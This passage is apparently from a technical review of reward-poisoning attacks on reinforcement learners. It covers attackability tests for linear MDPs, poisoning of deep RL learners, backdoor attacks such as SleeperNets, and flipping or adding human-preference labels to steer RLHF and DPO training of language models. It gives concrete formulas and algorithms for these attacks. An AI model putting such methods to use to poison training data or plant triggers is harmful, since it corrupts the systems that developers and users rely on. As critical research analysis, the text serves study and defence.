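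Here r_target is a low estimate of the target action's average reward, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest plausible averages for any action. The last term is large enough to cancel any later advantage from the deviation. In the counterexample, with the averages known exactly and ε = 0.1, the reported reward for moving out of A on the first step is 0.25 − 0.1 − 0.75 = −0.6. Any value below −0.1 would have worked, but the attacker cuts the reward more than necessary because they don't know where the move leads. The total alteration still grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

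### When one reward gives away another

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues study linear MDPs, in which each state-action pair has d features, φ(s, a), known to the learner. The expected reward at step h is a weighted sum of these features, φ(s, a)·θ_h, with weights θ_h. The next-state probabilities are a mixture of d fixed probability distributions, and the features determine the mixing proportions. The learner can therefore predict the reward for an action it has rarely tried. An ordinary table of states and actions is the special case in which each pair has a feature of its own.

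They call an environment attackable if, for any no-regret learner, some attack makes it follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, at a total cost that grows more slowly than T. To test for this, they look for altered weights θ† that give the target policy the largest possible margin in Q-values:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\epsilon^*=\max_{\epsilon,\,\theta^\dagger}\quad & \epsilon\\
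\text{subject to}\quad & Q_{\theta^\dagger}\big(s,\pi_\dagger(s)\big)\ \ge\ Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a)+\epsilon\quad\text{for every other action } a\\
& \phi\big(s,\pi_\dagger(s)\big)\cdot\theta^\dagger_h=\phi\big(s,\pi_\dagger(s)\big)\cdot\theta_h\\
& \lVert\theta^\dagger_h\rVert_2\le\sqrt d
\end{aligned}
$$

The first constraint makes the target action better than every other action by at least ε. The second keeps the target action's reward at its true value, so the learner receives unaltered rewards while it follows the target policy. Both apply only in states that the target policy visits, so they don't restrict reward changes in other states. The third limits the size of the weights, and therefore the size of any single change.

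Fixing the target policy in advance makes the problem convex, as in Ma and colleagues' program. The environment is attackable exactly when ε* is positive. An attacker who would accept any of several actions in a state can use a version of the test that chooses among them, provided all the acceptable policies visit the same states. If the policies visit different states, the attacker has to test each one separately.

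Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues report that their test gives a margin of −0.1 (0.5 − 0.6) for Rangi and colleagues' counterexample. This margin is correct if altered rewards must stay between 0 and 1 and some episodes start in B. The limit on the weights alone would allow a reward of −1 for each move, and the target policy would then be better by 0.9.

### A one-step example

Suppose there is one state, episodes last one step, and each action's reward is its single feature times a shared weight. The feature is 0.5 for the target action and 1 for its rival. If the true weight is 0.8, the rewards are 0.4 and 0.8. Keeping the target's reward at 0.4 forces the weight to stay at 0.8, so the rival's reward stays at 0.8. The target's margin over its rival can only be −0.4, so the attack fails.

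Suppose the learner estimates the weight by least squares. It prefers the target action only if its estimate of the weight is negative, since half of a positive number is less than the whole. But each time it takes the target action and receives the true reward, it adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the sum that determines the sign of the estimate. To cancel this, the attacker must alter rewards by a total of at least 0.2 for each episode in which the learner takes the target action, however the changes are distributed.

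In another example, each action has two features, (0.5, 0) for the target and (0.5, 0.5) for the rival, and both weights are 0.8. The rewards are again 0.4 and 0.8, but the target's reward now fixes only the first weight. The attacker can lower the second weight from 0.8 to −0.8, which cuts the rival's reward to 0 and gives the target a margin of 0.4. If negative rewards are allowed, the attacker can reach a margin of up to about 0.58 within the limit on the weights.

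Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call environments that fail the test intrinsically robust, but the protection also depends on the learner. In the single-feature case, an attacker could easily fool a learner that ignored the features and kept a separate average for each action. If the attacker reported a reward of 0 whenever the learner tried the rival action, the learner would settle for the target action's 0.4. The environment still counts as robust because their definition of attackable requires attacks to work on every no-regret learner, so one resistant learner is enough for an environment to qualify.

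Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove impossibility using one such learner, a version of LSVI-UCB. It estimates the weights by least squares, with a penalty on large weights, and adds a bonus to uncertain actions. A learner that follows the target policy in nearly every episode estimates that policy's rewards accurately, because the attack is limited to corrupting a small share of those episodes. If such a learner preferred the target policy, its estimates would solve the test with a margin of at least zero, which is impossible when ε* is negative.

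They describe the learner as standard LSVI-UCB, but their proof requires a penalty that grows with the square root of the number of episodes, while the standard version keeps the penalty constant. The modified learner's average regret still goes to zero, but their bound on its total regret grows as T^{3/4}, faster than the √T bound for the standard algorithm.

### Does the test recover the Q-learning threshold?

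Zhang and colleagues proved that an attack on a Q-learner can succeed if the cap on each alteration, Δ, is above a threshold, Δ₃. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues claim to recover this result by giving each state-action pair its own feature and replacing the limit on the weights with the cap. They state that the margin is then

$$\epsilon^*=\frac{2}{1+\gamma}\,(\Delta-\Delta_3)$$

The two-state example contradicts this claim, which would make Δ₃ the exact boundary between success and failure. In that example, Δ₃ is 0.95, but a fixed attack succeeds with a cap of 0.51 by raising the rewards for moving and lowering those for staying.

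That attack changes the target's rewards, which the test forbids. If the rewards for moving must stay at 0, the attacker must lower the rewards for staying to below 0, so the cap must exceed 1. The exact boundary is therefore 0.5 without the test's second constraint and 1 with it, and the formula gives neither value.

The last step of the proof is wrong. The proof starts from the band around the true Q-values and shows that the margin is at most 2Δ/(1 − γ) minus the target action's shortfall. This means attacks must fail when the cap is below the threshold that Zhang and colleagues call Δ₂, but it doesn't show that they succeed above it. The formula with Δ₃ follows from this bound only if γ is 0. The main test doesn't rely on the formula, so the mistake doesn't affect it.

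### Experiments on control tasks

Few realistic environments are linear in features known in advance. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues therefore used CTRL, a method that trains neural networks to find features in which an environment is approximately linear. Its training is partly random, so repeated runs on the same task produced different features. According to the test, some of the resulting versions of the task were vulnerable and others were robust.

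For each task, they collected 100 versions of each kind and attacked them for up to 20,000 episodes, using the attack that assumes full knowledge of the linear model. They created the target policies by training a learner on altered rewards. They judged each attack by the victim's behaviour, such as whether the simulated robot ran backwards, measured as a negative average speed.

| Task | Behaviour the attacker wanted | Goal met, if predicted vulnerable | Attack failed, if predicted robust |
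|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | Run backwards | 100% | 91% |
| Mountain Car | Head for the opposite hill | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | Hold the pendulum out sideways | 97% | 93% |

On FrozenLake, a small grid world, the figures were 98% and 93%.

They also checked whether the growth of the total attack cost slowed, by comparing the total with a straight line fitted to the first 500 time steps. The results agreed with the prediction in every vulnerable case and in 92% to 95% of the robust cases on the three control tasks. The check is weak because an attack whose cost per step fell slightly and then stayed constant would pass, even though its total cost would still grow linearly.

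The predictions are impressive for the learned versions, but they don't show whether the original tasks are vulnerable. Some learned versions of Half-Cheetah were vulnerable and others were robust, so the label depends on which features CTRL learned. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may not hold for the original environment, but they claim in their conclusion that the test predicts attack success there.

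The failures in the robust cases are also weaker evidence than the successes in the vulnerable ones, because they show only that one attack failed, and another might have worked. In 7% to 12% of the robust cases, the victim adopted the target behaviour anyway.

In their plots, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues measured how close the victim was to the target policy by comparing the two neural networks' weights. Networks with very different weights can behave identically, so a large distance doesn't show that the attack failed. The percentages in the table avoid this problem because they are based on behaviour.

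A separate experiment tested how errors in the model affect the prediction, using artificial linear MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions. When ε* was more than 0.1 from zero, adding noise to the reward weights almost never changed its sign. When ε* was closer to zero, the signs with and without noise agreed only 60% of the time at the highest noise level. Errors in the transitions had no effect, but even small errors in the features often reversed the prediction. This is a concern for the control tasks because their features are estimated.

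### Attacking without knowing the environment

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also designed a black-box attack for someone who knows the features but not the weights or transitions. It has two stages:

1. For the first T₁ episodes, the attacker supplies rewards designed to make the target policy look best. To choose them, the attacker looks for weights that favour the target actions and estimates how each action affects the value of the next state. Once the estimates are accurate enough to guarantee a margin, the attacker stops adjusting these rewards. The learner then mostly follows the target policy while the attacker records the true rewards.
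2. The attacker uses the records to estimate how much better each rival action is under the true rewards, with an allowance for error. A second convex program finds penalties that remove this advantage without penalising the target actions. The attacker also makes temporary corrections to the target's rewards to offset the false ones from the first stage.

Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the total cost is at most

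$$HT_1+d^{3/2}H^{5/2}|S|\left(\sqrt{T\,T_1}+\frac{T}{\sqrt{T_1}}\right)$$

A longer first stage gives the attacker better estimates, which reduces the last term, but it also requires more alterations and leaves the learner with more false experience. The attack cost grows most slowly, as T^{3/4}, when T₁ is proportional to √T. With 10,000 times as many episodes, the total cost would be 1,000 times as high, and the average cost per episode would fall by a factor of ten. If the cost grew as √T, the total would be 100 times as high.

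The guarantee holds only if the learner is of the UCRL type, every episode starts within a set of states chosen for the attack, and no action leads out of that set. The learner's experience must also be varied enough for accurate estimates, and both stages must achieve a large enough margin. The theorem assumes without proof that the temporary corrections are possible and that the learner's regret stays low enough after the switch to the second stage. The experiments used a simplified version with a first stage of 5,000 steps, so they don't test the theorem directly.

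If either stage fails to find a sufficient margin, the algorithm returns "non-attackable". Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues caution that this result means only that their method found no guarantee with the chosen states and available data. A different attack might still succeed, so the result doesn't prove that a system is safe.

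## Do these attacks work on deep reinforcement learning?

Most of the learners described so far keep a table with an entry for each state-action pair. That is impractical for a program that controls a robot's joints or plays a video game from screen images, because such a program almost never meets exactly the same state twice. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which uses many adjustable weights to compute Q-values or action probabilities from a description of the state.

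### What changes without a table

The attacker's calculations also depend on the table. Ma and colleagues' convex program has a constraint for every non-target action in every state, so a robot with continuous positions and speeds would require infinitely many constraints. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) note that researchers understand deep learning algorithms much less well than the older ones. The online attacks worked because a no-regret learner provably finds the best policy in whatever environment it appears to face, but the attacker has to assume that a deep learner will do the same.

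A table also stores each state's values separately, while a network uses the same weights in every state. Suppose the learner in the two-state example had a crude network that gave each action, staying or moving, the same value in both states. An attacker who lowered the value of staying in A would also lower it in B, so a change aimed at A could teach the learner to move in both states. But no attack could teach it to move out of A and stay in B. A real network can give an action different values in different states, but a change aimed at one state still affects others, which can help or hinder the attack.

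Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues avoid some of these problems by approximating the task as a linear MDP. Other researchers attack the network's training directly.

### Attacking the updates that are easiest to move

*Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) studies attacks on policy-gradient learners. These learners collect a batch of experience, make the actions that led to high rewards more likely, then discard the batch and collect another. The attacker sees each batch before the update and can change its rewards, actions or states. In a recommender system, the attacker could fake a click (a reward), insert a recommendation (an action) or change a user's recorded age (part of the state).

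The attacker can alter only a limited number of batches, and each only by a limited amount. For rewards, that amount is the root mean square change across the batch. The attacker doesn't know how the environment works. A white-box attacker can read the learner's policy. A black-box attacker trains a copy of the policy on the same data, so it still needs to know which learning algorithm the learner uses.

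The attack, called VA2C-P, repeats three steps for each batch:

1. The attacker searches for the best alteration within the limit. To attack rewards, they change one reward slightly, rerun the update on their copy and check whether the new policy is closer to the target. Doing this for every reward shows which way to change each one.
2. The attacker compares the policies that the copy would learn with and without the alteration.
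3. The attacker sends the altered batch only if the difference between those policies is among the largest so far. With 30 alterations left and 300 batches to go, it has to be in the top 10%.

Sun and colleagues define an update's stability radius as the smallest alteration that changes the resulting policy by more than a chosen amount in some state. The third step saves the attacker's budget for updates with a small radius. The attacker considers only the next update, because later batches don't exist yet. Xu and colleagues point out that the attack requires more computation than the learning itself.

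Sun and colleagues tested the attack on four policy-gradient algorithms and five simulated tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making robots walk and run. In most tests, the attack was meant only to lower the learner's reward. Attacking the most vulnerable updates worked better than attacking random ones in almost every case. The black-box version was weaker but still effective. Random changes to the rewards often did little and sometimes helped the learner.

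In the two main tests with a target policy, the attacker tried to make the learner always go right, in the pole-balancing task and in a lunar landing game. The attack succeeded whether the attacker changed states, actions or rewards. But this policy is probably easy for a network to learn, because every state requires the same action and what the network learns in one state also helps in the others. The tests are weak evidence about policies that require different actions in similar states.

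A method designed for deep Q-learners failed in most of the same tests. It alters each observed state to make the network favour the target action. A slight preference is enough for a Q-learner, which normally takes the action with the highest value. But a policy-gradient learner samples its actions at random, so if the target action has a probability of 0.51, the learner still does something else 49% of the time.

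### Lowering performance is a different goal

An attacker may only want the learner to perform badly, whatever policy it adopts. Sun and colleagues consider this harder than teaching a particular policy when the environment is unknown, because the attacker must first discover which behaviour is bad. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing a target policy at random, since random behaviour usually performs poorly.

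Xu and colleagues' attacker knows only the possible states and actions. It alters rewards by a consistent rule, as in Rakhsha and colleagues' online attack, so the learner trains as if it were in a different MDP. Xu and colleagues assume that a competent deep learner will find a nearly optimal policy for that MDP and take close to optimal actions on most steps.

In one version, called action evasion, the attacker penalises the learner whenever it does what the random policy would do. In a maze where only one turn at a crossroads leads to the exit, the learner may learn to avoid that turn if the random policy takes it. In an open space the learner could take another route, so in a second version, called action inducing, the attacker penalises every action except the random policy's. Both are more selective than adding the same amount to the reward at random steps. When every episode has the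 same length, this raises every policy's expected score equally and doesn't change which policy is best.

Xu and colleagues tested the attacks on eight simulated tasks with six deep learning algorithms, altering between 0.5% and 20% of the training steps. At least one of the two versions usually made the learner perform much worse. Exceptions included one type of deep Q-learner on the lunar landing game.

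These results don't show that an attacker can teach a chosen policy. Xu and colleagues measured only the performance of the best policy the learner found, and they list inducing a target policy among the goals their attacks don't cover. But when the learner has a fixed list of actions, the action inducing attack is a non-target-only attack with a randomly chosen target. To test it as policy teaching, an experimenter would have to choose the target deliberately and measure how closely the learner followed it.

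### Penalising distance from the target

Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do this and extend the rule to continuous actions:

$$\widehat R(s,a)=R(s,a)-\Delta\,d\big(a,\pi_\dagger(s)\big)$$

With a fixed list of actions, the distance d is 0 for the target action and 1 for any other. With continuous actions, d is the ordinary distance from the target action divided by the largest distance between any two actions. If a motor accepts forces from −1 to 1 and the target is 0.5, a force of −0.5 gets half the full penalty Δ.

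With a gradual penalty, the learner can detect whether it is getting closer to the target. Xu and Singh also tried a flat penalty for every action outside a neighbourhood of the target, which worked less well. The learner can settle far from the target if the neighbourhood is large, and may rarely find the neighbourhood if it is small.

The attacker doesn't need to know the environment or the learning algorithm, but does have to choose Δ. In the two-state example, Δ must be greater than 1, as in any attack that doesn't change the rewards for moving. Rakhsha and colleagues' U2 attack would use a huge number of observations to learn how much to cut each reward. Xu and Singh instead tried several values of Δ and found that when Δ was very small, the learner sometimes behaved almost as it did without an attack. An attacker with only one training run would have to guess, and a cautious guess would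 be large, making the attack easier to detect.

Xu and Singh prove that if, with probability at least 1 − p, the learner stays within an average distance δ of optimal behaviour in the altered environment, then its average distance from the target is at most δ + p. The average alteration is then at most Δ(δ + p). Most of this conclusion follows directly from the assumption that the learner can learn the altered task, so the case for the attack depends on the experiments.

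The experiments used three kinds of target policy: randomly generated, moderately good and expert. The table gives the learner's average distance from the target over all of training, first without the attack and then with it.

| Task and learner | Δ | Random target | Medium target | Expert target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, double dueling DQN | 5 | 0.68 → 0.02 | 0.36 → 0.08 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
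| CartPole, dueling DQN | 5 | 0.53 → 0.11 | 0.41 → 0.23 | 0.44 → 0.24 |
| Hopper, DDPG | 20 | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.54 → 0.17 | 0.52 → 0.21 |
| Walker2d, SAC | 30 | 0.31 → 0.10 | 0.50 → 0.33 | 0.54 → 0.30 |

The attack brought the learner closer to the target policy in every case. The figures for the first two tasks, which have a fixed list of actions, are the share of steps on which the learner deviated from the target. In Acrobot, where the learner swings a jointed arm upwards, the attack reduced this share from 68% to 2% for a random target.

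The results for Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, are much weaker. Two actions chosen at random would be about 0.4 apart on this scale, so an average distance of 0.33 isn't close. The learner may have ended up closer, since the average includes early training.

The random targets were the easiest to teach in all four tasks, which is surprising because a worse target generally requires a larger change to the rewards. One possible reason is that a randomly generated network chooses similar actions in most states, which makes it easy to copy. Another is that the penalty was already large enough for all three targets.

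Some of the changes to the reward are large, although Xu and Singh describe the budgets as limited. The average change per step is Δ times the average distance, which is 9.9 for the medium target in Walker2d. The expert policy earned 4,622 per episode, or about 4.6 per step in an episode of 1,000 steps, so the average change was about twice the expert's reward per step.

In another test, the attacker stopped after using up a fixed budget. In a hill-climbing task and a running task, the learner mostly kept following the target after the attack stopped and drifted away slowly. It rarely tried actions far from the target, so it took a long time to learn that their rewards had returned to normal. An attack that also added a bonus to the reward for the target action used up its budget sooner, and its effect faded faster.

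When the target was a constant action, the method worked about as well as VA2C-P on a simulated swimming robot and ran about 50 times faster. But the attacker still needs a target policy to compare the learner with. Xu and Singh produced the medium and expert targets by training their own learners, which an attacker without access to the environment couldn't do.

### Backdoors as target policies

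The policies considered so far may be noticed because they perform badly. A backdoor is harder to notice because the learner behaves normally until it sees a particular signal, called the trigger, and then takes an action the attacker chose. The trigger might be a small pattern added to a camera image.

This is policy teaching with a larger set of states. Each ordinary state has a copy that contains the trigger. The target policy takes the best action in the ordinary states and the action the attacker chose in the copies. Suppose the two-state learner can also see a light that is normally off. The attacker wants it to stay when the light is off and move when it is on. In tests with the light off, the learner would earn the full 10 and seem normal.

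The attacker has to show the learner the trigger during training, so they need to alter its observations as well as its rewards. TrojDRL, an early attack, adds a fixed bonus to the reward if the learner takes the attacker's action when the trigger is present, and subtracts the same amount if it takes any other action. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) shows why this can fail. Suppose the attacker's action leads to a state worth 0, another action leads to a state worth 10, and the discount factor is 0.9. With a bonus of 1, the attacker's action is worth 1 and the other is worth −1 + 9 = 8, so the learner ignores the trigger.

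A bonus of 5 would work here, but they give another example in which the return from the wrong action grows with the bonus, and no fixed bonus works if the discount factor is above 0.5. Fixed bonuses can also worsen the learner's ordinary behaviour, because it may take a longer route to collect more bonuses if triggers appear along the way.

### Cancelling the future

SleeperNets changes the reward according to what the learner can expect to earn later. Write a⁺ for the attacker's action, s for an ordinary state and s⁺ for its copy with the trigger. The altered rewards are

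$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{on the step that leads to } s^+:&\quad R-\gamma V(s^+)+\gamma V(s)\\
\text{on the step taken in } s^+:&\quad \mathbb 1[a=a^+]-\gamma V(s')
\end{aligned}
$$

The first change makes reaching the triggered copy worth the same as reaching the ordinary state, so the learner has no reason to seek or avoid triggers. The second change cancels whatever the learner would earn after its action. In the example, the attacker's action is now worth 1 and the other is worth −9 + 9 = 0. Assuming that the trigger never occurs naturally, Rathbun and colleagues prove that the best policy in the altered environment takes the attacker's action whenever the trigger appears and is otherwise optimal for the original task.

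The attacker can't see the values V, so they wait for an episode to finish and estimate V from the rewards the learner collected. They choose a small random share of the recorded steps, add the trigger to those observations and alter the rewards before the learner updates its policy. The attacker needs access to the machine running the training, but doesn't need a model of the environment and never changes the learner's actions.

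The experiments used PPO, a popular policy-gradient algorithm. The comparison included BadRL, which uses a trained network to find the states where the attacker's action would do the most harm. Success is the average probability that the learner takes the attacker's action when it sees the trigger.

| Task | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | BadRL | Normal performance kept with SleeperNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
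| Highway merging | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% | 99.0% |
| Safety Car (robot navigation) | 100% | 86.7% | 70.6% | 96.5% |
| Bitcoin trading | 100% | 97.5% | 38.8% | 100% |
| Car racing | 100% | 73.0% | 44.1% | 97.0% |
| Breakout (Atari game) | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Q*bert (Atari game) | 100% | 98.4% | 47.2% | 100% |

Rathbun and colleagues used weaker versions of the two rival attacks so that all three had similar access. TrojDRL couldn't change the learner's actions, and BadRL used a trigger designed by hand instead of an optimised one. Each figure is the average of three runs with the better of two reward settings for that attack. Normal performance varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 25.4% for SleeperNets in the navigation task, so three runs might be too few to detect a modest loss in it.

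The success rate also doesn't measure how much damage a backdoor would do. The experimenters recorded a normal episode, added the trigger to every observation and calculated what the learner would do, but never carried out those actions.

SleeperNets needed to alter very little data. The attacker altered observations only while the success rate was below 100%, which reduced the share of altered steps to 0.0006% in the trading task. In one set of highway tests, the attack reached a success rate of nearly 100% without the term that cancels future rewards in triggered states, so that term may matter less in practice than the proof suggests, at least on some tasks.

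The altered rewards can be arbitrarily large because they depend on the learner's expected future rewards, so a victim who looked for outliers might notice the −9 in the example. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents Q-Incept, a successor that keeps altered rewards within the environment's normal range. It guarantees success by also manipulating the learner's actions, using a technique called inception. Rangi and colleagues' attacker also had to interfere with actions when rewards were limited to the normal range.

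### Newer learners and real systems

Most of these results date from 2020 to 2024. In a 2025 survey, Wu and colleagues still describe research on reinforcement learning security as comparatively limited. In 2026, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues ran experiments on simulated control tasks much like the earlier ones. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026) study reward poisoning in a simulated radio network, where a deep learner controls a transmitter and a signal-reflecting surface. They evaluate the network by its data rate, so their work addresses lost performance and how to prevent it, not making the learner adopt a chosen policy.

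None of these experiments involved a physical robot, a live market or a recommender system with real users. In a simulator, the reward is a number passed between programs, so the experimenter can alter it exactly, at the right moment, and start again if the attack fails. An attacker outside a simulator would usually have much less control. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that poisoning a learner in practice remains difficult because of the computation required and the uncertainty of real environments.

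Sun and colleagues attacked very small policy networks, with two layers of 64 units each, so their results may not carry over to much larger models. Rathbun and colleagues mention fine-tuning large language models as an important use of reinforcement learning, but they didn't test their attack on one. In that setting, the reward often comes from another model trained on human preferences, so an attacker might target the preference data instead.

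## What if the reward is learned from human preferences?

It is hard to write down a reward for a good answer to an open-ended question, so developers of language models often show people two answers and train on their choices. An attacker who adds or flips these comparisons changes the learned reward indirectly. Each comparison records only which answer someone preferred, so the size of an attack is usually measured by the number of comparisons added or flipped.

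### Two ways to train on comparisons

Both common methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer y to answer z depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$\Pr(y \text{ preferred to } z)=\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

If the rewards are equal, people choose each answer half the time. If y's reward is 1.39 higher, they choose y 80% of the time.

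Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two stages. The developer fits a reward model to the comparisons, then trains the language model to earn a high reward. A penalty, weighted by β, keeps the trained policy close to a reference policy μ, usually the model as it was before this stage. The best policy under this penalty is

$$\pi(y)\ \propto\ \mu(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It solves this formula for r, substitutes the result into the Bradley-Terry model and adjusts the policy until it fits the comparisons. The two methods have the same optimal policy, as Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) note in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*. DPO in this form treats each answer as a single action with no later states, so it can't handle the two-state example.

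### Reversing a preference between two answers

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a and b, and 80 of 100 comparisons favour a. The fitted reward difference is log(80/20) ≈ 1.39. If the reference policy gives each answer equal probability and β is 1, both methods produce a policy that chooses a 80% of the time.

The attacker wants b. Flipping 31 labels leaves 49 votes for a and 51 for b, which is enough to make b more likely. Adding new votes takes 61, because a flip also removes a vote for a. The number depends on the reference policy and β as well as the votes:

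| Reference policy | β | Attacker's goal | Flips | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% a, 50% b | 1 | b more likely than a | 31 | 61 |
| 50% a, 50% b | 1 | b chosen 80% of the time | 60 | 300 |
| 90% a, 10% b | 1 | b more likely than a | 71 | 701 |
| 90% a, 10% b | 0.1 | b more likely than a | 36 | 80 |

A reference policy that favours a makes the attack much harder, but only if β is large enough to keep the learner close to it.

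### How many comparisons must an attacker add?

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, study an attacker who adds comparisons D to an existing dataset D̄:

$$\min_D\ |D|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert \pi_\dagger-\pi^L\rVert_1\le\epsilon,\qquad \pi^L=\mathrm{Learner}(\overline D\cup D,\ \mu)$$

The distance between the target policy and the learned one is the sum of the differences in action probabilities, with each state weighted by how often the learner starts there. Rewards are weighted sums of features, ω·φ. For DPO and for RLHF with a penalty, policies are log-linear, meaning an action's probability is proportional to e^{θ·ψ}, where θ is a list of weights and ψ a list of features. The attacker knows the environment and can find a pair of answers with any desired difference in features.

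The bounds come from a short calculation. Suppose there is no existing data, and the attacker adds n copies of one comparison with feature difference z. The learner also has a penalty of (λ/2)‖ω‖² on large reward weights. Training settles where the pull of the comparisons balances this penalty:

$$\lambda\,\omega=n\,\sigma(-\omega\cdot z)\,z$$

Taking the dot product of both sides with ω gives λ‖ω‖² = n·x/(1 + eˣ), where x = ω·z. The fraction x/(1 + eˣ) is never more than ξ ≈ 0.278, so the attacker needs at least λ‖ω†‖²/ξ comparisons to teach the reward weights ω†. With λ = 1 and ‖ω†‖ = 5, that is at least 90 comparisons. The most efficient comparison is one where the trained reward model gives the attacker's label a probability of 78%. A more obvious comparison has less effect because the learner soon gives its label a high probability.

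For each learner, Nika and colleagues give these bounds, apart from rounding:

| Learner | No existing data | With n̄ existing comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF, no penalty for leaving μ | at most ε′²λ\|S\|\|A\|/(ξσ²) | upper bound grows in proportion to n̄ |
| RLHF with the penalty | at most λ‖ω†‖²/ξ | at most (λ‖ω†‖² + 2n̄‖ω†‖/(1 − γ)²)/ξ |
| DPO | about λ(‖θ† − θ_μ‖ − √ε′)²/ξ | at least the number on the left, minus n̄ |

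In the first row, ε′ is the target policy's margin in overall score, and σ is small when the target's features are hard to distinguish from those of its neighbours. This learner optimises its reward exactly, so any positive margin is enough to make it adopt the target. If there is no existing data, the attacker can choose a tiny margin and succeed with a single well-chosen comparison. In the DPO row, ε′ is a tolerance on the policy weights, and θ_μ is the reference policy's weights.

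If the dataset already contains clean comparisons, the attacker's additions must also offset them. In the two-answer example with λ = 0, by the same calculation, the attacker needs 299 additions to make the learner choose b 80% of the time. Repeating the original pair takes 300, so inventing answers saves one comparison. The general RLHF upper bound is almost 1,000.

The published construction for unpenalised RLHF with existing data is flawed because it gives every new comparison a feature difference in the direction of ω†. The clean data usually pulls in another direction, and copies of that comparison can't cancel this pull. Choosing a feature difference along the direction of the clean data's pull fixes the problem without changing the number of new comparisons.

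### Is DPO harder to poison than RLHF?

Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes less exposed relative to RLHF as the target policy moves further from the reference policy. They compare a lower bound for DPO with an upper bound for RLHF, in tasks with a single action and no later states. The comparison is uninformative when the existing dataset is large enough to make the DPO bound negative.

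The difference is mostly one of scale. If both methods use the same features, a reward model with weights ω leads to a policy with weights θ_μ + ω/β. An attacker starting without existing data therefore needs 1/β² times as many comparisons for DPO as for RLHF. That is 100 times as many at β = 0.1 and a quarter as many at β = 2.

This happens because the comparison uses the same λ for both methods, although DPO penalises the change in θ, which is ω/β, and the other method penalises ω itself. If the developer multiplied DPO's λ by β², both methods would learn the same policy from any dataset, poisoned or clean. The theorem therefore shows that a stronger pull towards the reference policy makes a learner safer if the target is far from that policy, not that skipping the reward model does.

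### Flipping labels instead of adding them

A paid annotator usually can't add comparisons or change the answers, but can lie about which answer is better. Kusaka and colleagues look for the fewest false labels that produce a chosen reward model. They treat each label as a probability that the attacker can adjust, and assume that the answers' features stay fixed during training.

Under these assumptions, the learned reward depends on the labels only through the sum, over all pairs, of each pair's feature difference times its label probability. Any two sets of labels with the same sum produce the same learned reward. For example, if rewards depend on one feature, an attacker who flips one label on a pair that differs by 1 in that feature has the same effect as one who flips ten labels on pairs that differ by 0.1.

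If θ_O is the list of original label probabilities, θ_A is the list after some existing attack and the columns of Φ are the feature differences, the cheapest equivalent attack solves

$$\min_{\zeta}\ \lVert\zeta\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Phi\zeta=\Phi(\theta_A-\theta_O),\qquad 0\le\theta_O+\zeta\le 1$$

This is a convex program, or a linear one if the attacker minimizes the total change in the labels. Solving it can reduce the label changes needed for any label-flipping attack, however the attacker found it. The reduction tends to be largest when there are far more comparisons than features, because many sets of labels then have the same sum. Kusaka and colleagues report large reductions in that case. Real labels are binary, so the solution must be rounded, which may change the learned reward slightly.

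### Choosing which labels to flip

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* keeps the labels binary and applies the same idea to DPO with log-linear policies. Flipping label i changes the gradient of the training loss by a vector v_i, equal to β times the feature difference between the preferred and rejected answers. This vector doesn't depend on the learner's current weights, so the attacker can calculate it before training.

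Let g† be the gradient of the clean loss at the target policy. Training on the altered data ends at the target if the chosen vectors add up to −g†:

$$\min_{x\in\{0,1\}^n}\ \sum_i x_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_i\,v_i=-g^\dagger$$

Here x_i is 1 if the attacker flips label i. In the two-answer example with β = 1, the clean gradient at the policy that chooses b 80% of the time has size 60, and each flip reduces that size by 1, so the attacker needs 60 flips, as found above. In general, the attacker needs at least ‖g†‖/(2β) flips. With many features, even deciding whether any set of flips works is NP-hard.

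Two algorithms search for a solution. BAL-A represents the flips as points on a lattice, a regular grid in many dimensions, and looks for a nearby point while adding a penalty of M² for each flip. BMP-A is a greedy algorithm that repeatedly picks the flip whose vector lines up best with what remains to be cancelled.

BAL-A's answer is guaranteed to use each label at most once only when M is large, and the best answer is guaranteed to have the fewest flips only when M is small. In the test on real data, the first guarantee required M above 6.72 and the second required M below 1.32, so no value met both conditions. BAL-A still found nearly all the right flips when M was small.

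BMP-A is guaranteed to find the right K flips if all the vectors have the same length and the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two is below 1/(2K − 1). Low similarity also limits how large a gradient any attack can cancel. If each vector has length 1 and no two have a similarity above 0.263, ten flips can cancel a gradient of length at most 5.8, compared with 10 if the vectors were identical.

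The real data came from Stanford Human Preferences, a public set of comparisons, and a small language model computed the 768 features. In one test, both algorithms recovered all 7 flipped labels among 50. BAL-A took 0.69 seconds and BMP-A about 0.0001. The resulting policy was 0.224 from the clean policy and, as reported, about 0.012 from the target. The distance from the target is weak evidence of success, because it hardly changed at values of M where BAL-A no longer found the right flips. In a larger test with 10 flips among 401 labels, BMP-A did better when the experimenters chose comparisons with dissimilar vectors.

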